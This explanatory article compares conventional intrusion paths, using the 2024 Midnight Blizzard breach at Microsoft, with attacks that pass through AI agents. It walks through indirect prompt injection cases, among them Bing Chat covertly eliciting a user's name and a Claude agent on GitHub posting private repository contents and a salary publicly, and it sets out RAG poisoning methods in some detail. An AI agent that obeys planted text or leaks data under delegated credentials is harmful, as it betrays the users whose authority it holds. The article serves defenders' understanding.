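# How attack paths through AI systems differ from conventional attack paths

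## What is an attack path, and what does a conventional one look like?

An attack path is a chain of steps that takes an intruder from first contact with an organisation's systems to a goal such as stolen data. Each step gives the attacker what the next one needs. According to Microsoft's documentation for its cloud security product, the path usually starts at a point outsiders can reach, such as a server exposed to the internet, continues through whatever permissions and connections the attacker finds there, and ends at something valuable, such as a database of sensitive records.

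Conventional attack paths run through software flaws, stolen identities and movement from machine to machine. Now that organisations connect language models to their email, documents and business software, a path can also run through the text a model reads and the actions that follow from it. This comparison covers attacks that pass through an AI system, not ordinary intrusions that attackers carry out with AI's help. Attackers' use of AI is a large subject in itself. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), for example, draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year.

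An attack path is different from a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone in, though people often confuse the two. SpecterOps, a company that makes software for mapping attack paths, distinguishes them by where they exist in its post *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026). A flaw in a widely used product exists wherever people run that product in the affected configuration, whereas a path is specific to one organisation because it depends on how that organisation has set up its accounts, permissions and links between systems. Two companies can therefore have the same flaw and run very different risks. In the post's example, an attacker who has compromised a developer's computer may reach the company's source code, then influence the automated jobs that build and release software, then take on the cloud role those jobs run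 under, and finally reach the systems that serve customers. Each of those connections looks ordinary by itself, so some defenders use software to search for whole routes in a map of accounts, machines and permissions (an attack graph).

### The stages of a conventional intrusion

Defenders mostly take their names for the steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups these methods, called "techniques", by "tactic", the attacker's immediate goal. The part covering company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The comparison with AI systems needs seven stages. The defences beside them follow MITRE's *Enterprise Mitigations*, a list of standard protective measures.

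| Stage | What the attacker gains | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | A first point inside a system that the attacker controls or can influence | Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), software updates, staff training |
| Credential theft | Passwords, keys or tokens that belong to someone else | Password policies, protected storage for secrets |
| Privilege escalation | Rights that the attacker's current position does not have | Strict management of powerful accounts, software updates |
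| Lateral movement | A way from one compromised account, machine or service to another | Network segmentation, which walls off critical systems from the rest |
| Persistence | Access or influence that outlasts the session, process or password that first gave it | Regular audits of accounts, permissions and configurations |
| Command and control | A channel for sending new instructions to a compromised system | Filtering and inspection of network traffic |
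| Exfiltration | Data in a place the attacker can read | Filtering of outbound traffic, encryption of sensitive data |

Real intrusions seldom follow this order. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees warns students that attackers skip stages, return to earlier ones and explore their surroundings several times. One method can also serve several purposes. For example, the catalogue lists logging in with a real employee's password as a way to get in, stay in, gain rights and hide. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes a similar overlap between persistence and privilege escalation, because the operating system features that keep an intruder's program running may also run it with higher rights.

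Intruders can move laterally by installing their own remote access tools or by using legitimate credentials with tools already on the network. MITRE considers the second method potentially stealthier. The group that broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023 relied on legitimate credentials.

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Other security companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, disclosed it a week later in a short notice (Microsoft, 2024), and published a fuller technical account on 25 January (Microsoft, 2024). In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024) then laid out the events as a numbered attack path and filled some gaps by inference.

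The attack began in late November with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords against many accounts instead of many passwords against one. The attackers chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each, so that the failures stayed below the level that triggers a block. They also sent their traffic through residential proxies, which are home internet connections whose addresses ordinary customers use too. Because those addresses changed constantly, a list of known bad ones was of little use to defenders. One guess succeeded, on an old account in a test tenant. (A tenant is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and applications. Microsoft's employees worked in a different one.)

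That gave the attackers a foothold. The missing control was multi-factor authentication, which Microsoft says its current policies would enforce if the same team set up the tenant today. MITRE's *Multi-factor Authentication* (2019) recommends the measure for all critical systems, but an old test account may not have seemed critical, even though what it connected to made it important.

It connected to an old test application that used OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to data. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application use another service without the user's password, within limits called scopes. Microsoft says that this application had "elevated access" to the corporate environment and that the attackers compromised it. Robbins takes "compromise" to mean that they added their own credential to the application's registration. Microsoft did not explain how the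 test account got the right to do that.

The attackers could cross from one tenant to the other because of how Microsoft's cloud handles applications. Developers register an application in its home tenant, and each other tenant that admits it keeps a local identity for it, called a "service principal". Robbins points out that a credential stored with the registration also works for the service principals in other tenants. Whoever controlled the application in the test tenant could therefore sign in as that application in the corporate tenant, with all the rights it had there. This step gave the attackers both lateral movement and privilege escalation. Network segmentation between the two environments might not have stopped them, because the connection ran through an identity.

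The extent of those rights is partly a matter of inference. Robbins thinks the application most likely held a permission that lets its holder grant any application role to itself or to other applications, without the usual consent. Robbins infers this from what the attackers did next, which only a handful of the most powerful rights in the system would have allowed. If Robbins is right, the attackers had complete control of the corporate tenant at this point and could have done far more than read email. The missing control was a review of privileges, which is meant to find cases like this one, where an old test application had powerful rights over the company's main environment. Microsoft later advised its customers to audit every identity with high privileges, and to look hardest at those that are unknown, unused or unfit for their purpose.

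The attackers next created more OAuth applications. They also created a user account in the corporate tenant and used it to consent to those applications, which is the ordinary way a user admits an outside program. This consent needs no special rights if the program asks for little access, and Robbins notes that users cannot consent to more access than they themselves have. The new account therefore let the applications into the tenant but gave them little access.

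Even so, the attackers had gained persistence. Microsoft explains that intruders who misuse OAuth applications can keep their access after losing the account they started from, so resetting the guessed password would no longer have been enough to remove them. Microsoft does not say which check failed at this step. Its guidance recommends alerts when a user consents to a previously unknown application that requests lasting access, and when anyone grants an application powerful permissions. Its account does not make clear whether such alerts were running on its own tenant at the time.

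To reach the mailboxes, the attackers used the old test application to grant the new applications a role in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The role, "full_access_as_app", lets a program open mailboxes. According to Robbins, it gave the attackers standing access to every Microsoft employee's inbox. Microsoft says they used it on a very small percentage of accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff.

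Exchange Online can restrict an application to the mailboxes it needs, and Microsoft recommends doing so. That would probably not have helped much here, because attackers who could grant any role could have chosen the broad one regardless of how carefully administrators had limited the legitimate applications. An alert on the grant might have caught them. Robbins tells administrators to concentrate on the earlier step, where an application from outside the tenant held privileges inside it, and that seems the better place to have broken the path.

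With the role in place, the new applications signed in and collected mail through Exchange Web Services, an interface that lets software read and manage mailboxes. The attackers took emails and attached documents, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft's account mentions no malware and no separate channel for command and control. The attackers could send instructions as requests to Microsoft's own cloud, through the same kind of residential proxies as before. Investigators found the activity in the Exchange Web Services logs only some six or seven weeks after the password spraying began. Microsoft cut off the attackers' access to the email accounts on or about 13 January, according to its notice to investors, *Item 1.05. Material Cybersecurity Incidents*.

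The stolen mail contained passwords and other secrets that customers and Microsoft staff had emailed each other. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the attackers were using these to get into other systems, or trying to. They had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems, though in January Microsoft had seen no evidence of access to source code. They also increased their password spraying in February to as much as ten times January's volume. The attackers had also stolen correspondence with US government agencies. On 2 April 2024, CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* ordered agencies whose credentials were known or suspected to be exposed to reset them by the end of the month.

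Microsoft said in its first notice that no vulnerability in its products or services had caused the breach. A weak password and an application with too many permissions were enough, and the later steps used functions that administrators use every day. Conventional paths can therefore already run through permissions that someone granted to a program and forgot about, so the absence of a software exploit does not by itself make an attack on an AI system new. But the attackers in the Microsoft intrusion had some kind of credential at each step and used it themselves, while someone who attacks through an AI agent may never hold one.

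### An ordinary request through an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out over several steps. For example, an employee in a purchasing department might ask the company's email assistant to find out when a late delivery will arrive and tell the warehouse.

Before the model produces anything, ordinary software around it assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one response. The software includes the system instructions, which set out the developer's rules and the assistant's role. It adds a description of each tool the assistant may use, stating the tool's purpose and what a request to it must contain. It also adds the employee's prompt and agent memory, which is text stored from earlier sessions, such as a note of which colleague at the warehouse handles deliveries.

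None of this contains the delivery date, so the model first outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that other software executes. Here, the request is to search the employee's mailbox for messages from the supplier. The software runs the search and places the messages it finds in the context window. Material that arrives this way, whether emails, documents, web pages or database records, is called retrieved context. In many systems, the software fetches some of it before the model's first response. The model now has a date and outputs a second tool call, which sends a message to the warehouse. Finally, it tells the employee in a sentence or two that the job is done.

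The model cannot send an email itself. The surrounding software sends it, and signs in to the mail service with a delegated credential, which is a token, key or role that lets an agent act for a user or an organisation. This is often an OAuth token of the same general kind as those in the Microsoft case. The mail service receives a valid request under a valid credential, but the credential does not record which text led the model to make the request. An agent that acts on an outsider's text here is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

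The parts of the request differ a good deal in who can write to them.

| Part | Who normally writes it | Can an outsider write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer | Not normally |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or the company that supplies the tool | Yes, if the tool comes from an outside supplier |
| User prompt | The user | Yes, if the public can use the agent or the user pastes in outside text |
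| Retrieved context, including tool results | Whoever wrote the emails, pages, files or records | Yes |
| Agent memory | The agent or its software, from earlier sessions | Indirectly, if an earlier session stored outside text |
| Model output and tool calls | The model | Only by influencing what the model reads |
| Delegated credential | The user or organisation that grants it | No, but a tool call can put it to use |

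Retrieved context is the widest of these openings. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives the examples of a malicious database query result and a hostile website retrieved by a browsing tool. It also describes files in which an attacker has put instructions where people are unlikely to see them, such as hidden text, comments in a web page's code or altered metadata. The model may receive everything in the supplier's email file, including text that the mail program doesn't display to a human reader.

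Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model was asked to read. The attack is possible because a model takes in its instructions and the content it reads as one body of text. Attackers are also interested in the other parts in the table. ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. *Updates* (2025), its change notes, lists an agent's tool definitions and built-in knowledge among the things attackers try to discover, the databases behind retrieval as a source of data to steal, and an agent's tool calls as a way to exfiltrate data.

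In the purchasing example, an outsider can put text in front of the model by sending the employee an email that the search will pick up. If the text can sway the model, the email is a foothold, a point inside the system that the attacker can influence, even though the outsider hasn't guessed a password or signed in to anything. This foothold is weaker than the one Midnight Blizzard had at Microsoft after its first successful guess, because those attackers could try one action after another from the test account and see what happened. The sender of the email has to hope that the assistant retrieves the message, that the model acts on the text, and that the assistant has a tool and a credential that can do something the sender wants.

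## How can text give an attacker a way in?

A hostile email can influence an assistant because the model processes all the text in its context window in the same way. It receives the text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

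Special tokens mark whether each stretch of text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give these sources different weight. But these tokens are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and they do not force the model to treat the sources differently. An operating system blocks a program from opening a file without permission, whereas a model that finds a request in a tool result has only a learned tendency not to comply.

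### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model directly, usually to make it reveal its hidden instructions or break a content rule. This was the first form of prompt injection to attract attention. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the security company Preamble privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022, and the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September.

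Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text for someone else's model to read. They tested the attack on applications they built with tools for search, email and memory, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a page's code as comments, which the browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them.

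In one test by Greshake and colleagues, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. The chatbot asked about the user's plans for the next day and then about their work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. The researchers also found that Bing Chat accepted prompts from a web page that it would have blocked if the user had typed them.

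These demonstrations did not include success rates. In one, the researchers hid instructions in the comments of a software package to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but the effect was much weaker inside larger applications. The work still showed that the person attacking a model could be someone other than the person using it.

An attacker can get planted text to the model by putting it on a public page and waiting, emailing it to the target, or tricking a user into copying and pasting it. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *ECLIPSE* that a narrow definition of indirect injection covers sources such as web pages and emails, while a broader one adds tool descriptions, reusable instruction files called "skills", and agent memory, where planted text can outlast the session.

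### Comparison with three conventional ways in

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database queries by joining the developer's text to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database's query language, the database may run it as part of the command, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with gaps in it and supplying the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

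The NCSC had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. Language models have none, and David C thinks there is a good chance they never will. David C's post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy and limiting what it can do when someone confuses it.

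In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) group prompt injection with SQL injection and with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. But they also note that earlier surveys of web applications generally assume predictable processing and clear boundaries of trust. The comparison with SQL injection explains how prompt injection starts, but it is a poor guide to defence because prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

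A memory-corruption exploit also turns input into instructions. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more input into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites neighbouring values, sometimes including the one that determines what the processor runs next. The attacker needs a specific mistake in the program, which the supplier can correct with an update. Some processors also make these attacks harder by tagging memory and checking the tags.

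Someone who plants an instruction in an email doesn't need to exploit a coding mistake, because developers build models to follow instructions in ordinary language. There is therefore no faulty line of code for an update to correct. Greshake and colleagues say the attack takes less technical skill than other attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model. It is also less predictable than a well-made exploit, since the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next.

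Phishing seems to be the closest conventional attack, because it also uses ordinary language and needs no software flaw. A phishing email works when the recipient thinks it comes from someone with authority, such as a manager or a bank. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found something similar inside language models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different sources, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

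They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The classifier gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The model's internal representation of who was speaking followed the style of the text and hardly changed with the markers.

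This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion about the source and 70% when it measured the most. Text that sounds like the user can gain some of the user's authority, much as a forged email from the boss carries some of the boss's authority.

The victim of a phishing email can check the sender's address, phone the boss or question the reason given. Ye and colleagues gave models harmful requests along with forged reasoning in the models' own style. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. Rewriting the forgeries in a different style, with the same argument, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. So the forgeries worked mainly because of their style, not by persuading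 the models as a con artist persuades a victim.

The attacks also differ in scale. A phisher has to fool each recipient, whereas a single planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it (*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, 2026), even if those users never see the text.

### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies train their models to resist injection, much as organisations train their staff to resist phishing. The best-known method is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in April 2024. Its current version ranks the model provider's system message first, then the application developer's messages, then the user's. Tool results, including retrieved emails and web pages, come last.

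*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely. The model starts with all possible responses and works down the ranking of sources, keeping only the responses that satisfy each source's instructions. If a source's instructions would leave no responses, the model ignores them.

Read literally, this rule lets through a hostile request, such as one to send an extra copy of a message, unless it conflicts with an instruction from a higher-ranked source. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the original training also taught models to ignore lower-ranked requests for unrelated tasks. But deciding which tasks are unrelated takes judgement. For example, if the supplier's email tells the purchasing assistant that the lorry will come to a different gate, the assistant should pass that on to the warehouse.

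Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, using a second model as the attacker. The attacker wrote, tested and revised messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked instruction, while a short program checked each response. The tasks were easy, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure would show a problem with how the model ranked instructions, not with its ability to do the task.

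Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is a substantial improvement, but the model still failed against the human testers about one time in eight. It also did almost perfectly on an internal test of injections into agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers can write new ones. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

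*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that telling a model about the ranking in its prompt helps little. Some researchers have instead changed the model's input so that each token carries a signal about its source. The trained rankings also assume a few fixed kinds of source, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). A skill file may come from the organisation or from a stranger, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

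Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences work mainly because models have memorised familiar attacks. That would explain why models with nearly perfect benchmark scores still fail when people try new attacks. Rijo points out that training a model to rank instructions makes it favour some over others but does not keep them separate.

### Getting a planted text retrieved

Planted text can influence a model only if the model reads it. An attacker can therefore get in through retrieval only if they can write to a source, the system indexes the text, a query retrieves it, and the model follows it.

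An attacker can often write to a source easily, by publishing a web page or by posting a product review or support ticket that feeds a company's knowledge base. Getting the text indexed is less certain, because the system may clean documents before it stores them. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the hiding places in web content that survive cleaning. The defences it covers include stripping out page code and converting unusual characters to standard ones.

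Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an embedding model turns each stored text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system does the same with the user's question, scores every stored text by its similarity to the question, and places the few highest-scoring texts in the context window. To reach the context window, a text planted by an attacker has to outscore nearly everything else in the collection.

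Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker could get planted text retrieved and have it steer the answer by dividing the text into two parts. To steer the answer, they had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words that supported a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and checked that a model reading the passage would give that answer. The other part gets the text retrieved. In the simplest version, it is a copy of the target question placed in front of the passage, which makes the text more similar to the question. The attacker needs no access to the database, the embedding model or the model that answers.

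The researchers planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. When the planted texts contained only the copied question, the system retrieved them almost every time but gave the false answer in just 3% of cases. When they contained only the false passage, the rate was 69%, because the system often failed to retrieve them. On a second collection, the false passage alone succeeded every time, so an attacker does not always need the copied question.

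In the PoisonedRAG test, the researchers planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received little else. This favoured the attacker, and the attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more texts. PoisonedRAG plants false facts rather than commands, so training a model to rank instructions may do little against it.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that retrieval was the main obstacle for planted commands. Across 11 standard collections, an ordinary injected text never reached the top five results for a natural question. They kept the two-part design but replaced the copied question with a short string of tokens. A search program tries thousands of strings, keeps those that bring the planted text closest to the question, and generates new ones that resemble them. The search requires only ordinary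 paid access to the embedding model and costs as little as $0.21 per question. With five to ten tokens, a single planted text reached the top five almost every time in most of the collections, including some with more than five million documents.

A model does not always act on the text that a system retrieves for it. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, the system retrieved one planted email every time, but a single GPT-4o agent ran code that stole login keys in only 2–4% of trials. A group of cooperating GPT-4o agents ran such code in up to 80% of trials. The attacker also has to guess which embedding model the target uses. In one pairing, strings made for one embedding model reached the top results of another only 10% of the time.

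Chang and colleagues did not test their method against reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved texts by how well they answer the question. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested older attacks against reranking and chunking, the common practice of cutting documents into short pieces before indexing them. PoisonedRAG succeeded in 84–93% of cases with plain retrieval but in only 12–17% with both measures. Chunking split up the planted text, and the reranker ranked pieces higher if they answered the question by themselves.

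The researchers then designed an attack for this kind of system, in which each piece of the planted text could stand alone. It succeeded in 89–96% of cases, and four published defences reduced that only to 65–86%. However, it requires more of the attacker, who needs either models similar to the target's or a way to query the target's reranker for scores. The chunks were short, at 128 to 512 characters, and the shortest weakened older attacks the most, so PoisonedRAG might do better against a system that uses longer ones.

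The search method matters too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes an attack that required its planted texts to be retrieved together. This happened in 38% of cases when the system searched by similarity alone, and in none when it used hybrid retrieval, which typically adds keyword matching. Once the poisoned text was in the context window, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of trials on GPT-5.3 and 93.3% on Llama 4, though with only 15 trials per model. Ordinary choices about how to store and search documents can therefore stop many planted texts, but the results from Nie and colleagues suggest that this protection weakens when attackers design for it.

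### What the attacker no longer needs, and still does

Someone who sends a hostile email to an AI assistant never signs in, so the multi-factor authentication that could have stopped Midnight Blizzard does not apply. The sender does not need a software flaw either, so an organisation that installs every update on the day it appears can still be open to this kind of entry.

The attacker needs a way to write to something the agent reads, a good guess at what its users will ask, and wording that the model will follow. Attackers usually can't see whether the system retrieved a planted text or why an attempt failed. They can practise on a publicly available model, but not on the organisation's collection of documents. David C expects attackers will have to refine their attempts on the real system, and advises defenders to look for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

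## Whose authority does a hijacked agent use?

An attacker who has swayed a model with planted text also needs authority to open a mailbox or a database, meaning the rights that a system checks before it carries out a request. Conventional intruders get these rights by stealing a credential or raising the privileges of an account they control, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft. An outsider who hijacks an agent can skip both steps and use the agent's delegated credential. Every access check can then pass, because the owner gave the agent that credential and the request is within its limits.

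### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

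The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered the directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence. Blocking the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory might have stopped someone with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities,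 but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Users who aren't allowed to write to the billing file have no capability for it, so they can't give one to the compiler.

An email assistant resembles the compiler because it takes in text from strangers while holding the user's rights to the mailbox, but it is harder to fix. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the user's output and which wrote the statistics, so they could in principle attach the right authority to each. A model's tool call may result from the user's request, a stranger's email or both, and the surrounding software usually cannot reliably determine which.

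### What an outsider reaches through each type of credential

The damage an outsider can do depends largely on how the agent got its authority. An agent that operates a web browser often works in the user's own session, which is already logged in to email, shopping and work accounts. Anyone who steers the agent can try whatever the user could do on those sites without entering a password again.

An OAuth token lets an agent reach one service, and only within the token's scopes. If the token lets an assistant read mail but not send it, a hostile email can't make the assistant send anything, because the mail service will refuse the request whatever the model outputs. However, scopes often restrict the types of action an agent can take rather than the items it can act on. Permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox, so a hostile message about a late delivery could get the assistant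 to read one about salaries.

Some organisations instead give an agent a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose everyone at a company uses one assistant, whose account can read sales, personnel and legal files. The database receives every request from that account, whoever is asking. Unless the assistant's software separately checks each user's rights, an outsider who hijacks a junior employee's session may reach files that the employee isn't allowed to open. This is privilege escalation relative to the employee's rights, even though the agent's own rights haven't changed.

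An agent that runs in a company's cloud may have a cloud role, a set of permissions that a program gets through temporary keys. The role may cover storage, databases and other running programs. An outsider who steers the agent can reach whatever the role covers, and one who obtains the keys can do the same without the agent.

A small example shows how ordinary permissions combine. A software developer gives an agent a token that lets it read three repositories (project folders with a full change history), one public and two private. The agent may also post on the public one. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or suggestion) there, so an outsider can put text where the agent will read it.

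| Action | Outsider without the agent | Outsider who steers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public repository | Yes | Yes |
| Read the two private repositories | No | Yes, if the agent posts their contents publicly |
| Post on the public repository | Yes, under the outsider's own name | Yes, under the developer's name |
| Change or delete private files | No | No, because the agent has no right to do so |

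The outsider can now read three repositories instead of one, without obtaining a token. The service checks each request separately. It confirms that the account may read a private repository, then that it may post on the public one, but it doesn't check whether private text should end up in a public post. If the developer removes the account's right to post, the outsider can still make the agent read the private files but has to find another way to get the contents out.

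### Borrowed authority: the GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this attack on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that uses them on the model's behalf. Anthropic originally ran the protocol and later donated it to a foundation. Anthropic's post *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP developer kits at more than 400 million a month.

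Invariant Labs, a security company, set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Its researchers then opened an issue on the public repository, as any stranger could. According to *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's comment on the demonstration, they complained in the issue that the project's author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to go through the introductory files of all the author's repositories and write something about the author.

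The user in the demonstration connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and asked Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository. This one contained the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

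The attackers never had the user's token. The agent could see the private repositories because the server works on the user's own account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and an attentive user could have stopped the attack there. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Its post describes one successful attack, which shows that the path exists, but gives no success rate.

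All the tools in the demonstration worked as their developers intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. The company recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped this attack, because the agent had to read the public repository's issues and then access the private files. It would also prevent a developer from using an agent to copy a fix from one repository to another. Invariant Labs has an interest in recommending such rules because it sells software that enforces them, but its reasoning is sound with or without the product.

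GitHub (2025) added a narrower protection in August. Its server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks them by default if they contain an exposed secret, such as a password or key. GitHub warns that the scan won't stop leaks of other data. The scan would therefore probably have let through everything in the Pac-Man pull request, including the salary.

### Stolen authority: the Salesloft Drift thefts

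In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for sales teams. The attack path was conventional, and the attackers apparently didn't need to influence the chatbot's model, although reports at the time described the attack as linked to an AI agent.

Drift's customers connected it to other services, most often to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their dealings with customers. Each connection relied on an OAuth token that Drift stored. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June. During those months they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or the Amazon environment,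 or why it kept the tokens there.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, traced the next stage for Google's threat intelligence group, which calls the attackers UNC6395. From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to query the customers' Salesforce systems directly. They counted the accounts, users and support cases, then exported records in bulk. They seem to have mainly wanted more credentials, and they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not reach other accounts at the same companies, because those were not connected to Drift.

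Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the thefts stopped. *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Larsen as saying that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By early September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact. Companies named in the press included Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. The figure of 700 is the best available estimate of the scale, but it includes organisations that may have lost little or nothing.

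The thieves had much more freedom than someone who plants an issue on GitHub, because they could run a query, read the results and adjust the next one without having to manipulate a model each time. But they also left clearer traces. Larsen and colleagues published a list of the network addresses and software names that appeared in the thieves' requests, including many exit points of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In the GitHub demonstration, the requests came from the user's own client, as they normally would. Revoking Drift's tokens shut the thieves out, whereas a developer who replaces a hijacked agent's token with a new one of the same scope will have the same problem the next time the agent reads the planted issue.

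### Identities and tokens for agents

Many agents sign in as their user, so a service can't tell the two apart. One proposal is to give each agent its own identity. An administrator could then give the agent fewer permissions than its user, find its actions in the logs and cut it off without locking the user out. Much is still undecided. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

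An on-behalf-of token names both the agent and the user it is working for, whereas a separate agent identity doesn't record the user. A service can then allow a request only if both have the right to make it, which would close the gap that a shared service account opens. When one agent calls another, each can exchange its token for a new one that adds its own name and has a narrower scope. An OAuth standard, RFC 8693, already provides for such exchanges. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a post by the identity security company Oleria, reports that Uber based its internal agent system on this standard and that Amazon's cloud has offered such exchanges since April 2026.

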